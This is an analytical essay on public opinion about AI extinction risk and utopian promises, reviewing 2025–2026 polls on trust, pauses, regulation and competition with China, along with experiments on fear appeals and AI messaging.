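Disease and poverty, two of his main subjects, are concrete evils in Popper's sense. He also covers governance and the meaning of work, where people disagree much more about ends. His caution may make the promise easier to believe, but it can't do much to reduce distrust of him. Anthropic would sell the AI he describes, and a reader who suspects a sales pitch could see the modest tone as part of it.

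### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics consider the warnings a sales pitch too. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies seeking large investments need their technology to seem very powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. He counted the warnings of Amodei and of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as part of that pitch, "intentional or not". Coxon had denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. Serazio answered that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, and he accepted that the risks may be real.

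Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) went further, calling extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. It argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The suspicion dates back to at least 2023, when New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Elon Musk was a leading source of both technology hype and warnings of AI doom, though it allowed that he might believe the warnings.

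Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspected that AI executives had a political motive for warning of future catastrophe. He argued that they drew attention to it in 2023, when European lawmakers were negotiating rules on present harms such as discrimination. He contrasted them with tobacco companies, which had answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and nuclear companies, which had played down the chance of a disaster. He also noted that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. His evidence for the motive is mostly the timing, though, and he thought it unlikely that the executives had agreed on a plan.

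The main reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing is that they are bad for business. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* noted that Anthropic researchers' statements had led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Big Technology concluded that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing. It saw a clearer benefit for the whistleblowers, who can expect book deals and podcast appearances, but did not think this made their warnings wrong.

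Yudkowsky and Soares replied in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book, that they and other researchers had warned about superintelligence years before the companies existed, when they had no product to promote. They also noted that Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023 as head of OpenAI, he left that threat out and talked about issues like privacy and disinformation. He would probably have mentioned extinction there if he were using it to sell AI. Their main point was that one can't tell from an executive's motives whether AI is dangerous.

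They are right about that, but Serazio never claimed otherwise. He was writing about what the warnings do for the companies, and neither he nor Big Technology gives sales or investment figures to show whether the warnings help or hurt. The warnings could do both, by impressing investors and alarming voters.

People who dismiss the warnings do not necessarily want faster AI either. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) attacked the extinction forecasts in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by Pull the Plug, a British campaign critical of AI. He found no evidence for the forecasts and was equally scornful of Altman's prediction of extreme wealth for everybody, recalling that Bill Gates had promised in 2004 to end spam within two years. He worried instead about everyday harms such as copyright theft.

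### What the public doubts

Ordinary people could distrust the promise of utopia itself, the people making it, or their own chance of sharing in the benefits. American polls from 2026 suggest that distrust of the people making the promise and doubts about sharing in the benefits are more common than distrust of the promise itself.

In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Respondents could say yes to more than one aim.

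| Aim | Yes |
|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 71% |
| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

The two shares add up to 149%, so at least 49% must have said yes to both power and scientific advances. So about half the public, or more, thinks the companies are working on cures and also pursuing their own interests. The question was about aims, and someone can believe a company wants to cure cancer without expecting it to succeed.

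Most Americans have little trust in the people promising utopia. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 45% of Americans said they had no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% answered "not so much". Only 3% had a lot. When YouGov (2026) asked in February about trust in AI itself, a smaller majority, 58%, had little or none. The questions differ in wording and date, so the gap is only weak evidence that people trust AI somewhat more than the executives.

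Few Americans are confident that everyone will share in the gains from AI. In a May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. 8% answered "very likely" and 28% "somewhat likely", while 64% thought it unlikely. Democrats were the most doubtful, but most Republicans also thought it unlikely. The question was only about economic gains, so it can't show whether people also expect the rich to keep new cures for themselves.

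People who doubt that AI's gains will be shared also tend to be pessimistic about AI in general. Among those who thought shared gains unlikely, 69% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, while 55% of those who thought them likely were optimistic. YouGov's figures imply that the doubters make up more than four-fifths of all pessimists. The doubt may cause the pessimism, or people who already dislike AI may give a negative answer to any question about it.

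Some people also doubt that AI will deliver the promised benefits. In Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose to 39%, from 31% a year earlier. Another 52% thought it did equal amounts of each, so fewer than one in ten saw more good than harm. Respondents were judging AI in general, however, not a future superintelligence. Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, but in a 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of five countries, only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

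Disbelief in AI executives does not fully explain why people doubt their promises, because it should make people doubt their warnings too. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People may believe executives' warnings about their own products more readily than their praise, and they also hear warnings from academics and former employees. Distrust of other people may add to the fear. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

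Older Americans have the most to gain from faster development in the simple gamble. In the CBS News poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over believed that AI companies were pursuing scientific and medical advances, compared with 65% of people under 30. Yet in YouGov's May poll, the oldest group was the most likely to say that AI was moving too fast, also at 79%. They may think AI is more dangerous than younger people do, or doubt that any cure will come in time for them. Some may not want a much longer life.

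### Whether people want the promised future

In 2013, Pew Research Center asked Americans about medical treatments that would slow aging and let the average person live to at least 120. While 38% said they would want the treatments, 56% said they would not, though about two-thirds thought most other people would want them. About two-thirds also thought only wealthy people would have access. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years.

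These answers are old, and people may have pictured 30 extra years of frailty instead of the lasting youth in Bostrom's calculation. Turning down a hypothetical treatment is also easier than turning down a real one. But if the answers are even roughly sincere, they greatly reduce V. A man of 40 who expects to live to 80 and sees no value in any year after 90 would gain at most 50 more years from superintelligence instead of 40 without it. V is then 1.25, and he should accept an extinction risk of at most 20%, far below Bostrom's 97%.

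### How distrust changes the gamble

Suppose a woman thinks that, if humanity survives superintelligence, there is a chance s that the promised future will really reach her. If it doesn't, her life will have some value w. The good outcome is then worth sV + (1 − s)w to her, and the highest extinction risk she should accept is

1 − 1/(sV + (1 − s)w).

If sV + (1 − s)w is below 1, she should refuse whatever the risk. The table compares a woman who would keep her present life if she didn't get the promised benefits (w = 1) with one who would end up worse off, perhaps because she lost her job (w = 0.8). It uses the earlier values of V, 2 for a modest hope and 35 for the very long life Bostrom describes.

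| Chance that the promise reaches her (s) | V = 2, w = 1 | V = 2, w = 0.8 | V = 35, w = 1 | V = 35, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 33% | 29% | 94% | 94% |
| 10% | 9% | None | 77% | 76% |

Distrust matters a great deal when a person's hopes for utopia are modest. If she thinks the promise has a one-in-ten chance of being kept, the risk of extinction she should accept falls from 50% to 9%. If she also expects to lose out when the promise fails, she should want a ban on superintelligence even if it carried no risk of extinction.

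Distrust does much less to lower the risk a person will accept if she believes the prize is enormous. With V at 35 and w at 1, her trust would have to fall to about 3% before the acceptable risk dropped to 50%. Berlin's worry about people who believe in a perfect future therefore also applies to people who only partly believe in one.

People can discount the warnings as well. If someone sees doom and utopia as parts of the same sales pitch and cuts the chances of both by the same proportion, comparing the two still leads her to the same choice between faster development and a moratorium. But jobs or copyright may well matter more to her than either extreme.

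Distrust changes her answer only if she doubts one prediction more than the other. Doubting the warnings more should make her readier to accept faster development, while doubting the promises more should make her favor restraint. Polls suggest that many Americans doubt the promises more, since most worry about human survival and most doubt that everyone will benefit. But people can worry about a danger they think is quite unlikely, so these majorities don't show how much people's estimates of the two outcomes differ.

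## What polls show people want

Few polls ask people how likely they think extinction and utopia each are, so surveys give only a rough range for how many people hold the all-or-nothing belief. They are more informative about which policies people want. In September 2026, most Americans wanted slower AI development and strict safety rules, but support for a halt depended heavily on which other options they were offered.

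### How many people hold the belief

The share of Americans who seem to expect or fear that AI will destroy humanity ranges from 17% to 73%, depending on the question. The lowest figure comes from a survey Public First conducted for Politico between September 13 and 15, 2026. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 American respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three groups together, which led to headlines like Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But someone who sees a moderate risk may still think the disaster quite unlikely.

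Two polls from around the start of June fall in between. YouGov polled people on a statement adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a survey for the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters whether AI was likely to cause extinction.

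| Poll (2026) | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| YouGov, May–June | Everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence | 22% (50% disagreed) |
| The Argument, May–June | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Politico, September | The risk of destruction is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |

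The wording of a question can also create some of the fear it measures. In 2023, YouGov changed its extinction question because the old one could lead people to assume that AI might end humanity. The new version listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and asked people about their concern unless they had said extinction by AI was impossible.

None of these answers shows who holds the all-or-nothing belief. Someone who thinks extinction and paradise are equally likely should disagree that everyone will die, and many who agree may not expect paradise under any circumstances.

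Surveys that measure hopes and fears separately are more useful here, because the totals limit how many people can hold both. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of these, 49% expected AI to be mostly or very risky for society, and 26% expected it to be mostly or very beneficial. So at most 26% expected both high risk and high benefit. The true share is probably much lower, since people who see great danger in a technology often see less benefit in it. Half the respondents chose the middle answer, "somewhat beneficial". The survey's examples of AI included self-driving cars and photo apps, so people might answer differently about superintelligence.

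Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, asked 2,000 adults about superintelligence, which it called "superhuman AI". The institute has an interest in the answer because it published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Respondents first read that proponents expected enormous benefits from such AI and that critics warned of extreme risks. Then 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop it, and 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% accepted both reasons.

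That is about as close as a poll has come to counting people who take both extremes seriously. But people can accept a reason without expecting the outcome, and these people may think something in between is more likely. The question about risks was also confusing, since some of the 23% who called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI probably just meant that extinction would be bad.

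Far more people combine hope about medicine with worry about nearly everything else. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults about AI's effects over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of those adults, 57% expected a good effect on medical research and 17% expected one on the country overall, so at least 40% expected a benefit to medical research without thinking that AI would be good for the country. Across that survey and a second one in the summer, medical research was the only one of 13 areas where optimists outnumbered pessimists.

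CBS News found a similar mixture of fear and hope among 2,051 adults in mid-September. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and an even larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. They also thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, which helps explain why so few wanted AI stopped completely.

### How the choices change the answer

Five questions from September 2026 produced very different amounts of support for restraint.

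| Poll | What people were judging | For restraint | Against, or other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% |
| Data for Progress | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" | 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Politico | Pausing or continuing | 48% pause | 31% continue, 22% don't know |
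| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | 23% other options or no opinion |

The safety standards probably got the most support because they require the least. People who want superintelligence soon can support them, and so can people who want it banned. Quinnipiac mentioned that standards might slow development but named nothing that people would lose as a result. Politico gave respondents a harder choice, because the alternative to a pause promised large benefits to humanity.

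Politico's poll also didn't include a slowdown as an option. If everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% would also choose a pause, then the other 18 points of Politico's 48% probably came mostly from people who would rather slow down. Others who wanted a slowdown may have chosen to continue or said they didn't know. Many of the people who choose a pause in a two-way question may therefore prefer a slowdown.

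The share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast is fairly steady from poll to poll. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February, and YouGov found 65% around the start of June. In Pew's poll, 19% called the pace about right and 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's poll, 27% called the pace about right. Its three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who were unsure, so some of that 27% may have no opinion.

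### One survey, three results for a ban

The clearest evidence that the alternatives matter comes from a single survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose between pairs of policies:

- mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%
- mandatory safety standards beat a ban by 66% to 21%
- a ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%

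When the alternative was no regulation, 63% supported the ban, three times as many as when the alternative was safety standards. The ban was really a moratorium, because it would have stopped systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe. The institute concluded that the 63% were mostly refusing to leave AI unregulated. That seems right, since most people chose regulation over a ban when they had the option.

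In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is close to the moratorium that only 21% preferred to safety standards. The two proposals differ somewhat, since AI could become more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But the way the questions were asked probably matters more, because the 82% were agreeing with a reasonable-sounding statement and had no other policy to choose. An advocate of a moratorium could accurately quote 82% or 63% from this survey, and an opponent could accurately quote 21%.

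The institute published the result for each pairing, but it also chose the options. It campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI development, as quoted in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. One option was safety standards to prevent AI from making bioweapons or escaping human control. Another was no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. Hardly anyone in government or industry would defend the no-regulation option in those words. The result might have been closer if the alternative to the standards had been a light-touch law.

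An earlier survey by the institute, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, had a similar result. In January 2025, 48% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, and 18% preferred no regulation. About a third were undecided, and they may have disliked both policies.

The Future of Life Institute's survey let respondents support more than one option. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, so at least a third must have supported both. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. These answers are better read as policies people find acceptable than as demands.

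When Bryson Gillette asked for a single position on superhuman AI, 64% said developers should either never build it or build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable, including 30% who said never. Respondents had just been told about both enormous benefits and extreme risks, so this is the nearest thing to a poll of people who have heard that AI will either kill everyone or solve everything. The survey had no comparison group that wasn't told this, so the 64% may have already held that view.

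Data for Progress found even more support, 68%, for the Sanders and Casar bill. The firm promotes progressive causes, and two progressives wrote the bill. As Common Dreams reported, the poll asked more than 1,300 likely voters only whether they supported or opposed the bill, with no option to regulate AI without halting it. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that adding that option would have greatly reduced support.

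### Who wants to go faster

Few Americans say AI is developing too slowly. The share was 8% in the AP-NORC poll, 2% in Pew's and 1% in YouGov's. If the promise of a cure for cancer made many people impatient, we would expect more of them to give this answer.

However, these figures understate support for rapid development. AI was already advancing very quickly in 2026, and the 19% to 27% of each sample who called the pace "about right" were accepting that speed. Others may support fast development without wanting companies to go faster. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 16% were content for the development of superhuman AI to continue under current conditions. Two-thirds of this group were men, and 39% were under 35.

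The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) described an Axios Harris poll in which 23% preferred rapid progress even if companies made mistakes, while 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that took longer. Those mistakes could be as minor as a faulty chatbot, so the 23% weren't necessarily accepting a risk of extinction.

Support for building AI was strongest when the question was framed morally. Eom and colleagues asked whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits, and 36% agreed while 34% disagreed. Only 27% thought creating AI was wrong regardless of the benefits, and 50% disagreed. These answers concern AI in general, including medical research and photo apps. They suggest that few people reject the technology itself, which helps explain why a slowdown is more popular than a stop.

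### When China enters the question

Many Americans accept competition with other countries as a reason to develop AI faster when a pollster asks about it alone, but most reject it when they have to weigh it against safety. CBS News found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

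In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks to the country and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development, and two in ten chose rapid development. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, according to TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over becoming the first country with extremely powerful AI.

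The wording of both polls made caution attractive. Few people want to seem careless, and the careful approach in the institute's poll meant keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could easily choose it. Neither poll included the possibility that caution might let China win.

AP-NORC asked adults how important several government priorities were, rather than making them choose one. About 80% said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reported. Republicans gave more weight to competition than Democrats did. This suggests that the argument for racing China loses in polls partly because people care less about that competition, and not just because pollsters make caution sound appealing.

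People can want both to slow down and to beat China if they think the American lead is large enough, or if they expect an agreement that slows both countries. In the 2024 poll, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop *any* country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found 55% in favor of coordinating safety standards with allies and 26% against.

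These results fit the prediction that people who accept the race argument will prefer joint restraint to restraint by their own country alone. They don't test it properly, because neither question offered a halt that China would also join and inspectors could verify.

Trump voters are more willing to take risks to keep the lead in AI. In the September Politico survey, nearly half said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead means taking risks, according to Irtafax. They were almost evenly divided between a pause (44%) and continued development (40%), while voters on the left preferred a pause by 58% to 28%.

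But people can accept risks to stay ahead and still want rules. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, reported that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. The race argument seems to reduce their support for a pause much more than their support for regulation.

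Fear of AI can even increase support for some uses of it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. People who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They may have thought their country needed such systems because the technology was dangerous in other hands.

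This is one of the few findings on how individuals' fears relate to their own policy preferences, and it is consistent with the race argument. However, military AI is a narrower subject than superintelligence, and the risks were not specifically extinction. People in every country also gave the least support to weapons that kill without human control, out of the six uses the researchers described.

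### Party, sex, age and country

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on some questions about AI and differ by more than 20 points on others.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 84% | 83% |
| AI is mostly or very risky for society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 49% | 47% |
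| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% |
| Support for a pause and a superintelligence ban (Data for Progress, September 2026) | 72% | 63% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |

*Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports the AP-NORC figures. The parties agree most about the danger of AI and about not building AI that nobody can control. They differ widely when a question invites people to judge the government, which Trump leads. Trump also opposes a slowdown, so a Republican who calls the pace too fast is disagreeing with him. Some of the variation may reflect changes over time, since the polls are up to a year apart. But even in the same month that AP-NORC found a 22-point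 gap, CBS News reported that views did not closely follow party.

Women are consistently more cautious about AI than men. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. The December Fox News poll also found that women were more in favor of going slowly. The pattern extends beyond the United States. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which men were more positive about AI in every country. It suggests that women may be more negative because they suffer most from deepfakes and AI-assisted harassment. If so, some of the demand for restraint has little to do with fear of extinction.

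Age is harder to interpret because polls disagree about whether the old or the young are more worried.

| Question | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| AI will be bad for the country (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 47% (18–29) | 30% (65 and over) |
| AI is mostly or very risky for society (Eom and colleagues, October 2025) | 57% (18–25) | 44% (65 and over) |
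| More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65 and over) |
| Companies should get AI right, even if slower (Axios Harris, 2025) | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (baby boomers) |

Sampling may explain part of the disagreement. The AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels, while Annenberg used a panel built by random selection. But two Fox News polls also found opposite age patterns. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor careful development. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, the older group was more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Older people may object more to AI in their daily lives, while younger people may worry more about its effect on their future.

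Annenberg's results only slightly support the idea that older people would be the most eager for faster AI development. In its first survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30. But in the summer, 70% of the older group thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, close to the 74% of the younger group who thought so.

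Most of these findings are from the United States, but the Politico survey asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax reported that between 31% and 40% in each country wanted to continue developing more powerful AI, and that more people wanted a pause in every country. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Canadians and Europeans gave broadly similar answers to Americans, although political differences were larger in the United States. All six countries are fairly rich, and people in poorer countries might be more willing to accept the risk if they have more to gain.

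### Whether expecting extinction makes people want a halt

The most direct test would compare the policies favored by people who think extinction is likely with those favored by everyone else. Several pollsters have asked the same people about both extinction and policy, but none seems to have published that comparison. Testing the full all-or-nothing belief would also require asking how much good people expect from AI if it doesn't destroy humanity.

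In the American part of the Politico survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction and 48% wanted a pause. These totals imply that, of the people who saw that risk, between about 17% and 76% wanted a pause. If everyone who wanted a pause also saw the risk, 15% of Americans saw it and did not choose a pause. If instead all of the 37% who saw less risk or had no opinion chose a pause, only 11% of Americans both saw the risk and wanted one.

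Blaze Media emphasized that 17% of voters on both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 26% on the left saw a significant risk, compared with 17% on the right, and 72% on the left saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 61% on the right. Support for a pause was also 14 points higher on the left. One would expect this if fear of extinction increased support for a pause, but the two groups also disagree about Trump, regulation and China, and any of these could explain the difference in support.

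The same pattern doesn't appear when countries are compared. On average, 12% of people across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17% of Americans. Yet American support for a pause was in the middle of the range. If that belief strongly increased support for a pause, American support would probably have been higher, although six countries are too few to rule out a weaker effect.

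The Future of Life Institute scored its survey respondents on how well they knew what AI could already do. Among those with high scores, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. High scorers also supported strong regulation more, but their favorite approach was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, while an immediate pause was the second most popular choice among low scorers. People who take extinction more seriously may want careful approval of new systems more than a halt. Education could also explain the difference, since 53% of high scorers had a college degree, compared with 22% of low scorers.

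Worry about job losses is a competing explanation for why people want to restrain AI. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it, and that worry about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. Voters who fear unemployment and voters who fear extinction could both ask for a slowdown, but retraining or a guaranteed income might satisfy the voters worried about jobs and would not reassure those worried about extinction.

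Most people who expect AI to cause human extinction do not even make it a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of respondents thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all respondents) did not name AI as one of their two top issues. Jain suggested that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may also have meant extinction in the distant future, or given a dramatic answer to a question they had never considered.

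Voters do favor restraint when asked directly about candidates. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that about seven in ten would prefer a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails to one who wanted rapid development. The question left out every other difference between the candidates, and in a real election a voter who fears extinction may still choose the one who promises lower grocery prices.

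## What experiments with messages about AI have found

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a warning about extinction makes people want AI stopped. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then ask everyone the same questions, so a difference between the groups too big to be chance must come from the message. A few teams have done this with messages about AI, mostly in the United States. Psychologists had already spent decades testing whether frightening people about their health changes what they do.

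### What research on fear predicts

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* outlines one theory of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model. According to this theory, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. They then judge whether there is a remedy that works and that they can carry out. Frightened people who trust the remedy act against the danger, while those who see no remedy deal with the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or dismissing the warning.

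Unlike a smoker, who can quit, someone who fears superintelligence can't do much about it alone. They can vote or sign a petition for a moratorium, but whether that protects them depends on AI companies, their government and probably China. If the theory is right, warnings of extinction should increase support for a moratorium mostly among people who think one would work.

Tannenbaum and six colleagues (2015) pooled experiments on fear appeals published between 1962 and 2014. According to Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say*, the experiments came from 127 papers and involved more than 27,000 people, and the messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behavior. The messages worked better when they described a severe danger that was likely to strike the audience, and when they named an effective remedy. One of the psychologists, Dolores Albarracín, said there were "no identifiable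 circumstances under which they backfire". Naming a remedy seems to help, but there is no sign in the pooled results that a warning without one makes things worse.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute about this, in which critics say that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and rarely work. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. One experiment can go wrong by chance or because of badly chosen pictures, so the average across 127 papers is a better guide, although those papers studied threats quite unlike superintelligence.

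Two of Tannenbaum's other findings favor campaigners for a moratorium. Fear appeals worked better when they asked people to do something only once, and signing a petition is a one-time act. They also worked better on mostly female audiences, and women are more cautious about AI than men in nearly every poll.

Messages that stir people's feelings may still not make them act. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomized climate experiment, participants read letters that an AI system wrote in the voice of someone living in the future. The letters moved them emotionally but did not make them more willing to act, even when the supposed writer was a future child. In *The Wages of Fear?*, McQueen (2018) argued that fear can be a rational and motivating response to climate change, and that appeals to hope may motivate people less.

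### A sentence of doom and a sentence of salvation

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that tested both halves of the all-or-nothing belief on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that, according to some people, AI can "solve many of the world's problems". A second group read that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third read both sentences in random order, and a fourth read neither.

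The researchers asked how strongly people supported developing AI, paying for AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. They reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

| Message | People | Average support | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| AI can solve many problems | 504 | 2.59 | 0.91 |
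| AI could end humanity | 490 | 2.41 | 0.93 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 | 0.86 |

The hopeful and frightening sentences moved opinion slightly in opposite directions. The gap between the two groups (0.18) was statistically significant, but neither group differed clearly from people who had read no message. In a later review of this experiment, Palm and colleagues put support for developing AI at 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with no message.

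People who read both sentences scored only 0.05 points higher than people who read neither. With groups of this size, the true effect probably lies between a fall of 0.06 and a rise of 0.16. The effects of the two sentences seem to have roughly cancelled out. The frightening sentence alone lowered support by 0.09 and the hopeful one alone raised it by 0.09, so adding the two effects gives an expected score of 2.50, close to the actual 2.55.

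An unchanged average could hide a split, with some people becoming eager for AI and others wanting it banned. A large split would have raised the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. Instead, the group that heard both extremes had the lowest standard deviation of the four. Hearing both may have moved people toward the middle, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

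However, the experiment is weak evidence about the all-or-nothing belief. A reader can easily ignore a sentence beginning with "some say", and neither sentence described outcomes in between as unlikely. Because the score combines three questions, it would hardly have changed if the messages had increased support both for developing AI and for banning it. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT became famous, both extremes also probably sounded more like fiction than they do now.

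Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures. Support was lowest (2.22) among those who saw menacing film robots with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Apple's and Amazon's voice assistants with the hopeful sentence. This gap of about half a point suggests that stronger messages could have larger effects.

### Bad news goes further than good news

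Palm and colleagues suspected that one sentence was too little to change many minds. In May 2024 they ran an experiment with 3,165 Americans, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another described its risks in the same areas. A comparison group read only a definition of AI.

On a seven-point scale, the article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the one about risks lowered it by 0.67. The paper reports the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. One pair may be a copying error, so the exact sizes are doubtful. But the risks article also had the larger effect on beliefs about what AI would do to jobs, health care and other parts of life (a fall of 0.80, against a rise of 0.40 from the benefits article), which makes the general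 pattern believable.

The article about benefits did not reduce support for federal regulation, though the researchers had expected it to. The article about risks increased that support by 0.21. It also increased agreement, by 0.31, that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI. An optimistic message can therefore make people keener on AI without making them want fewer rules, while a pessimistic one increases both opposition to AI and demand for caution.

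The groups may not have been perfectly comparable. Palm and colleagues dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so the people left in the article groups may have been somewhat more patient or more interested in AI.

Brodeur and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their 2025 experiment on AI and the environment. Reading about AI's heavy electricity use lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Reading that AI saves energy made people more hopeful about the environment but hardly changed their view of AI's effect on humanity. It also raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, but that policy was closely related to the text they had read, which was about energy use in buildings. It made little difference whether the message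 came from a scientist or a journalist.

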